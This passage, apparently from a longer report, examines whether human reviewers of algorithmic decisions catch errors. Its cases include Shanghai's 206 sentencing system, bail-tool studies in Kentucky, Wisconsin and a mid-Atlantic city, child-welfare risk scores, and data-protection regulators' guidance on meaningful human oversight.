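The Supreme People's Court still holds that judges decide. In March 2026 its president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature that the technology must remain an aid and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

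However, the 2022 Opinions also encourage courts to develop software that warns of deviations from the usual standards of judgment. They list this software under court management, separately from the tools that help judges. A judge may be free to refuse help with a draft but unable to stop her court from checking the finished draft against other cases. The freedom to refuse is also hard to enforce because, as the Blavatnik School of Government points out, the Opinions are policy guidance and not binding regulation.

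### Sentencing recommendations in Shanghai

Shanghai's "206" system is one of China's most ambitious legal tools, and one of the few with published figures on how judges respond to it. The city's high court developed it with the technology company iFlytek to support police, prosecutors and judges throughout a criminal case. It can check whether the required evidence is present, find similar cases and recommend a sentence. *Smart Courts, Smart Justice?* (Papagianneas, 2024) reports that each step taken in the system leaves a record, and cites an argument by Rachel Stern and colleagues that constant surveillance will make judges more cautious about departing from the average.

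*When Algorithms Meet Justice* summarises Wu and Lin's study of the system, which used data from Shanghai's prosecution service. The software uses more than 50 factors, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven him. It often affects a case well before a judge sees it. Most Chinese criminal cases now involve a procedure in which suspects plead guilty in return for leniency, and a prosecutor may show the suspect the system's prediction during negotiations. He might say the system predicts three to five years, and offer to recommend about three in exchange for a plea.

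The prosecutor reviews the system's proposal first and then makes his own recommendation, which the judge can accept or reject. Wu and Lin found that judges accepted 75.8% of the recommendations prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it. Cases with AI support also took 23% less time.

The difference of about 10 percentage points has several possible explanations. The software may have helped prosecutors recommend better sentences. It may have made judges more reluctant to disagree, because a recommendation backed by a database looks harder to challenge. Or the software may not have affected anyone's decision.

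The last explanation would apply if prosecutors used the system more in routine cases. Suppose judges accept 80% of recommendations in routine cases and 50% in unusual ones, with or without AI. If 86% of the AI-supported cases were routine, judges would accept 75.8% of those recommendations. If only 52% of the other cases were routine, they would accept 65.6%. These invented shares reproduce both published figures, even though the software has no effect in this example. Routine cases would also take less time.

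Wu and Lin's summary does not explain why some cases had AI support and others did not. Prosecutors who chose to use the system might have been more experienced, or they might have started using it when judges were already becoming more willing to accept recommendations.

Judges can use the 206 system too. If a prosecutor recommends the 10 months that the software suggested, and the judge gets the same figure from the software, their agreement is weak evidence that 10 months is right, because both relied on the same source. A high acceptance rate could therefore hide a mistake that neither of them had looked for.

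Wu and Lin report from their fieldwork that prosecutors who saw the recommended sentence first found it very hard to depart from it, even when the case seemed to call for something different. They call this anchoring, but fear of blame could also be involved, and the two would be hard to tell apart by watching prosecutors at work. A prosecutor who privately expected 18 months and recommended the system's 12 might have changed his mind, or he might have decided that 12 was easier to defend.

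Wu and Lin also found that the system offers an excuse. If a sentence turns out to be wrong, the prosecutor can blame the software, the developer can blame the prosecutor, and the judge can blame both. The Supreme People's Court says that whoever makes the decision is always responsible. If that held in practice, following a bad proposal would be as risky as making any other mistake, and the excuse would be worthless. Wu and Lin worry that the blame is instead spread so widely that nobody bears much of it.

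### A low score as protection from blame

So far, proposals have made reviewers more cautious about departing from them. A proposal can also make a reviewer bolder if it recommends something she wants to do but would have been afraid to do alone.

A judge who releases a defendant takes a visible risk. Suppose that needlessly detaining someone costs her 10, but releasing someone who then commits a crime costs her 30, because the newspapers will print her name. If p is the defendant's risk of committing a crime, she releases him only if

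30p < 10(1 − p),

so the risk must be below 25%. Now suppose a tool rates him as low risk. If something goes wrong, she can say that she followed the official assessment, and the mistake costs her only 20. She will release anyone with a risk below 33%. A defendant whom she puts at 30% would have gone to jail before and now goes home, although her opinion of him is the same.

The clearest evidence for this effect comes from Kentucky, which introduced a new bail law in 2011. Albright found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions in marginal cases by 50%. That would be a rise from 20 to 30 of every 100 marginal defendants, for example.

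Albright's research is especially useful because, as McLaughlin and Spiess note, it isolates the effect of the recommendation itself. A judge can learn something new about a defendant from a score and change her mind, but a recommendation attached to the score may add no facts about him. If the recommendation still changes her decision, the reason is probably something other than new facts about his risk. One plausible reason is that it protects her from blame, which fits with how some Virginia judges said low scores gave them a second opinion to cite. But she might also follow a recommendation because she respects official policy or wants to save time.

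The protection of a low score improves the judge's decisions only if she was too strict without it. If the public would regard releasing a dangerous person and detaining a harmless one as equally bad, she ought to release anyone with a risk below 50%. In that case, fear of the newspapers was making her far too strict, and the low score moves her closer to the right decision. But if releasing a dangerous person really is three times as bad as detaining a harmless one, she was right to release only people with a risk below 25%, and the protection makes her too lenient.

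McLaughlin and Spiess's main model assumes that, apart from the extra blame for departing from a proposal, the reviewer wants the same thing as the authority, so the extra blame can only do harm. In a real court, though, the judge may already be worried about the wrong things before any tool is introduced, and a proposal could make that better or worse.

A high score also protects a judge who wants to be harsh. She can give a young man a longer prison sentence than she otherwise would and cite his score if anyone objects. She probably needs this protection less than a lenient judge does, because few people will ever learn whether he would have stayed out of trouble.

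Following a machine's proposal does not always protect the reviewer either. A reviewer who expects to be blamed for the machine's failures, like the operators Elish describes, may be blamed whether or not she follows it. She then has little reason not to do what she thinks is right, unless departing from the proposal takes too much paperwork.

### The case for requiring reasons

An authority may have good reasons to make departures harder. Virginia judges must explain in writing why they went outside the sentencing guidelines, and such rules predate concerns about artificial intelligence. A judge who has to write down why one burglar deserves three years when others got one year may realise that she has no reason. If she has a reason, the defendant can challenge it in a higher court.

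The rule can also improve decisions if reviewers are overconfident. An official might be right only 45% of the time when she feels 65% sure that a proposal is wrong. If she needs no extra justification to depart, she changes 100 such proposals, correcting 45 errors and creating 55. If the burden of justification raises her threshold for departing to 73%, she leaves all 100 unchanged, and 45 errors remain instead of 55.

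It discourages good departures just as effectively as bad ones. If a second official is right 65% of the time when she feels 65% sure, changing 100 such proposals would correct 65 errors and create 35. But she leaves them alone too, and the public is worse off. An authority cannot know which kind of official it employs unless it has checked whose departures are right.

Reasons are also supposed to expose discrimination. As with a lender's exceptions, a pattern appears only across many cases. If a judge cites "seriousness of the offence" to detain 40 Black defendants whom the tool would have released, but only 10 such white defendants facing similar charges, someone who compares the cases can ask her about the difference. If the authority files the explanations and nobody reads them, reviewers still have to write them, but such patterns go unnoticed.

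Reviewers can also discriminate by agreeing with proposals. If a judge readily follows harsh proposals for one group but questions them carefully for another, she has to explain the resulting lenient decisions for the second group but not the harsh ones for the first. A rule that required reasons for agreement as well would at least remove this difference.

The argument about appeals has a similar gap. Reasons help a person whose reviewer departed from the proposal, but the people who most need help may be those whose reviewer should have departed from it and did not. The loan applicant with a namesake's debt on his record would learn nothing from a rule that requires reasons only for departures, because the employee who accepted his low score would not have had to give any.

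Who reads the reasons also matters. Some Chinese rules call for reasons in the judgment, and others for reasons to the court's leaders. When a court explains in its judgment why it did not refer to a Guiding Case that the defence had cited, the defendant can use the explanation in an appeal. When a judge explains a deviation to her court's leaders, the explanation may help them control judges, but it does little to help anyone challenge a sentence, because the defendant may never hear of it. In Shanghai, according to Wu and Lin, defence lawyers have no access to the 206 system and often do not know that the prosecution has used it.

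The Chinese reforms also show that requiring people to record an action can deter them from taking it. Court leaders who intervene in a judge's case must record the intervention, and research cited by Papagianneas found that this requirement made them hesitate because they could not tell how the record would affect their careers. This partly achieved the reformers' aim of reducing improper interventions. But some leaders became afraid to carry out supervision that the rules required, and others avoided recording their interventions.

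## Whether overrides correct errors or add them

A rule that discourages overrides reduces errors only if most of the overrides it prevents would have been wrong. Courts and lenders struggle to check this because nobody sees whether a jailed defendant would have come to court or a refused applicant would have repaid.

### The missing outcome

Suppose a tool recommends jail for 100 defendants because it rates them likely to miss court. A judge follows it for 60 of them and releases the other 40, of whom eight fail to appear. That is only 20%, so it is tempting to conclude that the tool exaggerated the danger and that the judge was right to override it. But the answer depends on what the 60 people in jail would have done:

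| | Judge chose well | Judge chose at random | Judge chose badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released defendants who missed court | 8 of 40 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Jailed defendants who would have missed court | 36 of 60 (60%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Total who would have missed court if released | 44 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 11 of 100 |

A judge who chose well released the reliable people in a risky group, while one who chose badly jailed them. The court's records contain only the table's top row, so they look the same in every column.

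Random assignment of cases can supply some of the missing information, as in the New York bail study, because it gives different judges similar defendants. Suppose a more lenient colleague releases all 100 of a comparable group of defendants, and 44 miss court. About 44 of the original judge's 100 defendants would probably have missed court too if she had released them all. Only eight of those she released did, so about 36 of those she jailed would have, which means she chose well. If only 11 of her colleague's defendants missed court, then only about three of those she jailed would have, which means she chose badly.

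Few judges release everyone, so researchers often have to estimate what would happen under a judge who did. They plot each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants with a bad outcome, such as missing court, then draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. If 16% of released defendants miss court under judges who release 80% of them, and 18% do under judges who release 90%, the line reaches 20% at full release. The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the most lenient judge, which is a safer assumption if some judges already release nearly everyone.

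### The Wisconsin bail trial

Researchers can also randomise whether a reviewer sees the algorithm's proposal. Kosuke Imai and colleagues did this in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the study as the first real-world field experiment of its kind. At an arrested person's first hearing, the judge either set cash bail or ordered release on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge received scores from the Public Safety Assessment and a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond.

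Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases:

| | Judge did not see the proposal | Judge saw the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge more lenient than the proposal | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher than the proposal | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decision matched the proposal in about 75% of the cases where the judge saw it and about 70% of those where the judge did not, so seeing the proposal raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points. The judge set cash bail about equally often (in 25.2% of cases without the proposal and 25.6% with it), because the judge became harsher towards some defendants and more lenient towards others.

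Randomisation also gets around the missing outcome. Suppose each half of the trial had 1,000 defendants. Nobody knows how many would have behaved well if released, but the number should be about the same in both halves, because chance decided who went into which. If 600 people behave well after release in the half without the tool and 620 do in the half with it, then about 20 fewer harmless people faced cash bail when the judge saw the proposal, whatever the unknown total was. Mistaken releases are visible anyway, so

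change in errors = change in mistaken releases − change in correct releases.

Ben-Michael and colleagues made this comparison for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. They found no significant change in the judge's error rate for any of the three outcomes, and the estimates were fairly precise. They also found no sign that the judge got better at choosing which proposals to reject.

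Following every proposal would have meant cash bail for about 36% of defendants, compared with 25% under the judge's decisions. The trial never used the tool without a judge, so the researchers could calculate only a range for how well it would have done alone. Even at the most favourable end of that range, following the tool would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did, without clearly preventing more misconduct.

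Whether that makes the tool worse overall depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, the judge did better if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear. For violent crime, the judge did better even if needless cash bail is only 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits such a crime. Across all defendants, the researchers found no weighting between 0.01 and 100 at which the tool was clearly better.

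They also gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, an openly available language model, and asked it to choose. It too set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge. A newer model, or one with access to the whole case file, might do better.

These results, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as final findings. They count cash bail as an error whenever the defendant would have behaved well without it, even if he paid and went home the same day.

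### Bail judges compared with their own tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a larger study, reached a much less favourable conclusion about judges. It examined 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool recommended release for about 84% of defendants and detention for the rest. Judges detained 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention, overriding the tool in 18% of cases.

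A judge may override the tool because she disagrees about who is dangerous, or because she is willing to take more risk than its designers were. Angelova and colleagues wanted to test only her judgement about people, so they compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate among the same number of people with the lowest scores.

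Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them, or 20%, commit misconduct. If only 12, or 15%, would have done so had she released the 80 with the lowest risk scores, her discretion raised the misconduct rate by 5 percentage points.

Some of those 80 low-scoring defendants would be people she had jailed, so the researchers estimated how those people would have behaved if released by extending the line across judges. Without this estimate, they could have said only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool, because they would have had to allow for every jailed defendant behaving well and for none doing so.

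The estimate was 90% after accounting for the random assignment of judges. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The journal version, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), also reports 90%.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen defendants at random, though the margin of error is about 28 points either way. To do worse than chance, judges must tend to jail the safer people. Among released defendants, 15.9% got into trouble, but the researchers estimate that the rate would have been only 14.7% if the court had released everyone. For every 1,000 defendants, that means 147 would have got into trouble, and about 132 of them were among the 830 whom the judges released. That leaves only 15 of the 170 jailed defendants, or about 9%, who would have got into trouble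 if released. The calculation is rough, and the jailed group could have been somewhat riskier than the released one, but it gives no sign that the judges were good at picking out dangerous people.

Releasing everyone would therefore lower the rate of misconduct among released defendants but raise the total number of incidents, in this calculation from 132 to 147. Whether keeping 170 people out of jail justifies the 15 additional incidents is a separate question from how well judges predict.

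In Virginia, many apparent mistakes by sentencing judges turned out to be leniency towards young defendants. Leniency towards one group seems less likely to explain the bail judges' results, because Angelova and colleagues found that at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool within each group, whether defendants were divided by age, race, education or the seriousness of the charge. When each kind of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society, the share rose to 91%. The law in this city also requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers warn that the same comparison would be hard in sentencing, where judges may lawfully pursue several goals.

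### What the more accurate judges used

The other 10% of judges did better than the tool. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues compared a more skilled group of judges with a less skilled one. They counted a judge as less skilled if she was at least 90% likely to have done worse than the tool, so the more skilled group probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the tool.

Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, and they treated the facts used in the score, such as criminal record and probation status, similarly. The difference seems to come from how they used information that the score leaves out. The report given to the judge included the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charge, and a pretrial officer's notes on any threat to a victim or signs of mental illness.

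Less skilled judges were more likely than skilled judges to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people about whom the officer had noted an aggravating factor, although those notes did help predict misconduct. When the researchers surveyed the judges, the more skilled attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled attached more to demographic factors such as race.

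For defendants with the same risk score, the more skilled judges were also about 10 percentage points less likely to set money bail and about 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions on release. Part of their advantage could therefore come from helping defendants stay out of trouble rather than from predicting who would.

After the less skilled judges handled the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The more skilled judges' release rate hardly changed. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's terms, the more skilled judges acted on relevant unrecorded information (U), while the less skilled judges' decisions contained more noise (ε).

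Hardly any of this information came from meeting the defendant. The judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. This weakens the argument that human review works because a person can listen, though it doesn't show what a longer hearing might have achieved.

Judges who use discretion well are hard to identify in advance, which makes it hard for courts to give discretion only to them. Years of experience, political affiliation and override rate did not predict skill, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group. Past results also helped predict a judge's later performance. Judges who appeared 1 percentage point worse than the tool in the first half of their cases were on average 0.69 points worse in the second half. However, most estimates for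 individual judges were too imprecise to show reliably how well each judge performed.

### How both results can hold

In Wisconsin the tool alone did worse than the judge, while in the mid-Atlantic city most judges did worse than the tool. The tools and courts were different, which may be enough to explain the difference in results. But the researchers also evaluated the tools differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the recommendations the tool actually made, including its strict cut-off for cash bail. Angelova and colleagues moved the cut-off until the tool released as many people as the judge did.

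An invented example shows how much this matters. Of 100 defendants, 20 would commit a crime if released:

| | People detained | Would have offended | Detained needlessly | Offenders released | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Tool with its own cut-off | 36 | 14 | 22 | 6 | 28 |
| Tool with the judge's detention rate | 25 | 12 | 13 | 8 | 21 |

A tool can rank people by risk better than a judge does and still make more errors than she does, because its designers set the cut-off too low. In that case, a study like the Wisconsin one would correctly find that the judge's overrides protect people from a harsh tool, and a study like Angelova's would correctly find that the judge is worse at telling who is dangerous. A court in this position could gain more by raising the cut-off than by persuading its judges to follow the tool.

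The studies also measure different effects of a proposal. The Wisconsin trial compared a judge's decisions with the proposals to the same judge's decisions without them. The proposals changed few decisions, so they couldn't have changed the error rate much, whatever their quality. The study of the mid-Atlantic city compared judges who all had the tool with a hypothetical court that always followed it. If judges largely ignore a good tool, showing it to them will change little, even if always following it could greatly reduce errors.

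Getting judges to follow more recommendations does not necessarily help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election. Misconduct rates changed little, and the judges returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. The timing suggests that they followed the tool to protect themselves rather than because they trusted its forecasts more.

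### Whom overrides favour

Overrides can also shift errors from one group to another. In Wisconsin, the judge's overrides were mostly lenient, and following every proposal would have led to an especially large number of needless cash bail decisions for non-white defendants. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to get into trouble. About a third of the judges released the two groups at more similar rates than the tool would have. The judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to be fairer.

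Albright (2023) found that in Kentucky, recommendations of lenient bail widened the gap in bail outcomes between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others.

Low-risk white defendants can get lenient bail more often than low-risk Black defendants even if no judge treats anyone differently because of race. Suppose one judge follows 80% of lenient recommendations and another follows 40%, whoever the defendant is. If 90 of the first judge's 100 low-risk defendants are white and 90 of the second judge's 100 are Black, 76% of the white defendants get lenient bail but only 44% of the Black defendants do. Judges could also produce a similar gap through selective adherence, which means following recommendations more often when they fit the judge's beliefs about a group. Training judges about racial bias might reduce selective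 adherence, but it would not close the gap in this example, where the two judges need a common policy on when to follow the tool.

Experiments can test for bias more directly, because everyone sees the same cases. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants had a financial incentive to predict accurately how defendants would behave if released before trial, and some also saw a risk assessment's prediction. The Berkman Klein Center (2018), a Harvard research centre, summarises the result as evidence of inaccurate and biased responses to the predictions.

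Participants in an online experiment lack a judge's training, and their answers don't send anyone to jail. But the experiment shows that testing a tool for bias is not enough, since people may respond differently to the same score depending on whom it describes. Green and Chen conclude that a court should use a risk assessment only after rigorous evaluation of its effects in practice.

### Proposals that people can adjust

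People seem to like having the power to override, whether or not they use it well. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave 292 people an online prediction task and let them choose between an algorithm's recommendation and an equally accurate one from another participant. For some participants the recommendation they chose was final, while others could adjust it.

Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and those who could adjust its recommendations chose it 7 percentage points more often. But being able to adjust the recommendations made their predictions less accurate overall, and they were less likely to adjust the least accurate ones.

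This is about the worst pattern a reviewer can have. In a yes-or-no decision, she would change a smaller share of the wrong proposals than of the right ones. Her review could then reduce errors only if more than half of the proposals were wrong, and an authority should not use a system with that error rate.

The participants in this experiment were not experts in the task. Sele and Chugunova say that the balance between acceptance and accuracy probably depends on how reliable the system is, how much the reviewer knows, and whether she can see and understand the information behind the recommendation. A lender could reasonably accept slightly less accurate decisions if its staff would otherwise refuse to use the score. But an authority that introduces human review to reassure the public should not assume that the review also prevents mistakes.

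*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis of broader research on people working with AI, similarly found that people with AI help did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. If an official is right in 70% of cases and a tool in 80%, together they might be right in 75%. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on whether it is compared with the official alone or the tool alone. These results are averages, and some combinations do better than both the person and the tool alone.

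### When staff can see that a score is wrong

Child-welfare staff provide one of the clearest cases of reviewers catching a system's errors. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker uses a risk score to help decide whether to send a social worker to the family. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) examines a system in which some of the scores shown to workers were wrong because the software had miscalculated facts about the family's earlier contact with child-welfare services.

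The fault let the researchers test the workers' judgement. They had both the score each worker saw and a recalculated score, so they knew which displayed scores were too high or too low. Call workers responded to risk that the displayed score missed, and were more likely to send a social worker when that score was too low than when the same score was correct.

Social workers' findings at the families' homes support those decisions. When call workers passed on a call for investigation and its displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, social workers opened a case more than half the time.

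The call workers' choices also seemed to improve after the tool's introduction, despite its faults:

| Result of the investigation | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Social worker opened a new case | 18% | 21% |
| Family already had an open case | 19% | 23% |
| No case opened | 63% | 56% |

The improvement could have other causes, such as a change in the kinds of reports that people made. Outcomes are missing here too, because nobody visited the families whom call workers screened out, so the figures leave out any child in danger whom the workers overlooked. A social worker's decision to open a case is also a human judgement and may be wrong.

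The workers had an advantage that most of the bail judges lacked. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), they could look up the correct information about a family in the agency's own records, and they had enough freedom to act on it. A worker could spot an error without predicting a child's future better than a statistical model. She could see, for example, that a family had a long history with the agency and that its score seemed far too low.

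## Which designs make review more than a formality

The child-welfare workers who noticed wrong scores could look up a family's history and were free to act on what they found. A bank clerk who sees only a score could not have done the same, however careful she was. Several data protection authorities now argue that human review can work only if the organisation relying on it creates the right conditions.

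### What the regulators ask for

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, is the fullest statement of this view. It adopts four conditions from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to change the system's decision, enough information to evaluate it, real freedom to depart from it, and "fitting intentions", meaning that she is trying to protect the people affected and not just to get through her cases.

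The EDPS holds the organisation, not the individual reviewer, responsible for these conditions. Like Green, it says that human review cannot justify using a bad tool, and that authorities should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights.

Poland's job centres provided almost none of these conditions. Between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. The way the system presented its results made them hard to check. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers lacked information, time, authority and incentive, and providing only one of these would probably have changed little.

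In the UK, a 2025 law defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The data protection regulator, the ICO, explains that phrase in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the guidance, a person should review the decision while it can still change, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to alter the result. This should happen in every case, because spot checks leave some decisions with no human involvement.

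EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the ICO's approach leaves a loophole for a person who presses a button while the system makes all the meaningful decisions. Under the draft guidance, such a person would not count as meaningfully involved, so the safeguards for automated decisions should still apply. But a regulator would have to discover how little the person does, and the organisation using the system has little reason to disclose it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. The guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice, which was forthcoming in November 2026 according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

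The Dutch data protection authority drew on research, court decisions and its staff's experience for its draft guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). After consulting on the draft, it published the final version in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. A lender, for example, would have to let staff read a letter about a hospital stay as well as the score.

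Much of this is advice. The ICO's criteria are sensible, but the ICO cites no experiments showing that reviewers who meet them catch more errors. The EDPS cites some experiments, along with many examples of reviews that failed. A failure like Poland's shows that the review lacked something, but adding it might not have been enough to make the review work.

### Information: judging before the proposal appears

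A reviewer who judges the case before seeing the system's proposal has to form her opinion from the evidence, without being anchored by the proposal. The EDPS suggests this order for non-urgent tasks and gives the example of radiologists who read a scan before seeing the system's assessment.

Recording the reviewer's first judgement also shows how much the system's proposal changes it. If the magistrate in the Malaysian drug case had written down a sentence before he saw the system's, a reader could compare his first sentence with the one he imposed.

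The most relevant evidence on showing reviewers the algorithm's advice later is the 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, whose participants rarely changed a prediction they had already made. The experiment does not show how many would have followed the advice if they had seen it at the start. The EDPS also cites a medical experiment by Gaube and colleagues, but it supports the measure only indirectly, because the doctors saw the advice early and did worse when it was bad.

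A tool can also have too little influence on a reviewer. Suppose a reviewer alone would be right in 70 of 100 cases and the tool in 80. They agree in 70 cases, of which 60 are right. In the other 30, the tool is right 20 times and she is right 10 times. If she always keeps her first answer, she is right in 70 cases. If she switches to the tool's answer in 18 of the 20 cases where it is right, and keeps her own in seven of the 10 where she is right, she is right in 85. So deciding before she sees the tool's answer helps only if she then seriously reconsiders the cases where they disagree, and someone who has just committed to an answer may be reluctant to do that.

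The main drawback of hiding the proposal from the reviewer is the extra labour, because she has to examine every case properly. In New York, spending a minute on each camera violation instead of five seconds would take 12 times as many reviewers. An authority could instead hide the proposal in a random tenth of cases, which would be enough to measure its influence on reviewers but would protect only the people in that tenth.

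Camera fines pose a further difficulty because an official sees only photographs that the software has flagged, so she knows what it proposed. To hide the proposal, the authority would have to mix in unflagged photographs. Adding one for every flagged photograph would double her work, and the authority would have to keep pictures of innocent drivers that it now deletes.

An easier way to make a reviewer think is to interrupt her. The EDPS recommends "awareness checkpoints", such as short questions about a scenario or simulated faults that she has to notice. A fines office could keep the button that issues the fine inactive until the official selects what the driver is holding (a phone, something else, or impossible to tell), which she cannot do honestly without looking at the driver's hand.

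Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe similar proposals for reducing racial and gender bias in American courts, including reminders built into the software and a slower pace of decisions. They point out that automation bias is mainly a problem of attention, not prejudice, so what works for one may not work for the other. The EDPS gives advice on checkpoints of this kind but no experimental results. Answering a question on each of 10,000 fines a month would take about 28 hours, at 10 seconds per question. The official may also get used to the question and, after a thousand photographs, select "phone" as automatically as she used to approve the fine.

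### Information: explanations, confidence and warnings

The EDPS recommends that systems explain their decisions, but it lists the belief that explanations improve oversight as a flawed assumption. The evidence it cites is mixed.

In a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. Some saw a machine's recommendation with various kinds of explanation. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. Bansal and colleagues also found in 2021 that explanations can increase over-reliance, but Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce it. People valued them most when the task was difficult, the explanation was simple, and a correct answer earned them something, such as money.

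These results may be compatible if the effect of an explanation depends on whether it gives the reviewer something to check. A reviewer can only believe or disbelieve "Poor payment history", and this kind of explanation makes a wrong score more persuasive. If the explanation is "An unpaid debt of €2,000, registered in March to a man born in 1961, lowered the score by 20 points", she can compare the year of birth with the applicant's passport and may discover that the score is wrong.

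Even a good explanation covers only the facts the system used. An explanation of a waiter's credit score might correctly list his steady payments but omit the closure of his restaurant, because no data field records it. The EDPS similarly warns that explanations tend to clarify routine decisions and may not reveal that a case is unusual.

For difficult decisions such as credit scoring, the EDPS suggests using models that are simple enough to understand directly. These are often less accurate than complex models, but the difference may be small in some courts. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac's more complex model predicted barely better than the official points score.

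The EDPS also wants systems to show how confident they are. A judge who reads "35%, just above the cut-off of 33%" learns more than one who reads "high risk". Confidence scores can also help a reviewer decide where to spend her time. In an invented example, a reviewer has 1,000 minutes for 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong. If she spends a minute on each, she catches 50 errors. If the system marks 200 proposals as uncertain, she can spend three minutes on each of those and 30 seconds on each of the others. She then catches 70% of the errors in the first group and 40% in the second, which is more than 50 in total if over a third of the errors are in the first group.

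| | Errors among the 200 uncertain proposals | Errors among the other 800 | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute for every proposal | – | – | 50 |
| More time for uncertain ones, with useful confidence scores | 60 | 40 | 58 |
| More time for uncertain ones, with useless confidence scores | 20 | 80 | 46 |

In the last row, the system is at least as likely to be wrong when its confidence is high, so the display makes review worse. The applicant with a namesake's debt would suffer, because a clear entry in a credit record would not lower the system's confidence. An authority should therefore test whether low confidence goes with more errors before it shows the scores to anyone.

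The EDPS supports its recommendation with a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. This shows that even experienced professionals need some protection from wrong suggestions. Displaying the system's confidence was one of the remedies proposed afterwards, but the result does not show that it works.

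A written warning is cheaper than any of these measures, which may explain why courts and legislators favour it. The court in *Loomis* required a list of warnings with every COMPAS score. The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to enable reviewers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that suppliers will treat this as a duty to send a notice. They also point out that suppliers control the design of the screen, but the organisation using the system controls the reviewer's workload, training and working conditions, which also contribute to automation bias.

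The experiments already described give little reason to rely on a warning notice. Skitka and the Joint Research Centre both warned participants about the systems they were using, but most of the problem remained. Neither experiment tested the same tool without a warning, so the warnings may have helped a little.

A general warning also doesn't identify which proposals are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and a warning leads the reviewer to change an extra 5% of all of them at random. She corrects five more errors and creates 45 new ones. Laux and Ruschemeier call this danger overcorrection. They suggest that legislators may have accepted it because they considered occasional human error tolerable if it kept power with humans.

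A warning about a particular fault should work better. New York's reviewers would have known exactly what to look for if they had been warned that "the software does not recognise the legal parking spaces on this route". Training can serve the same purpose. The EDPS recommends showing reviewers real examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. To do this, an authority has to find and record its system's mistakes, and update the record whenever the software changes.

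### Time: limits on caseload

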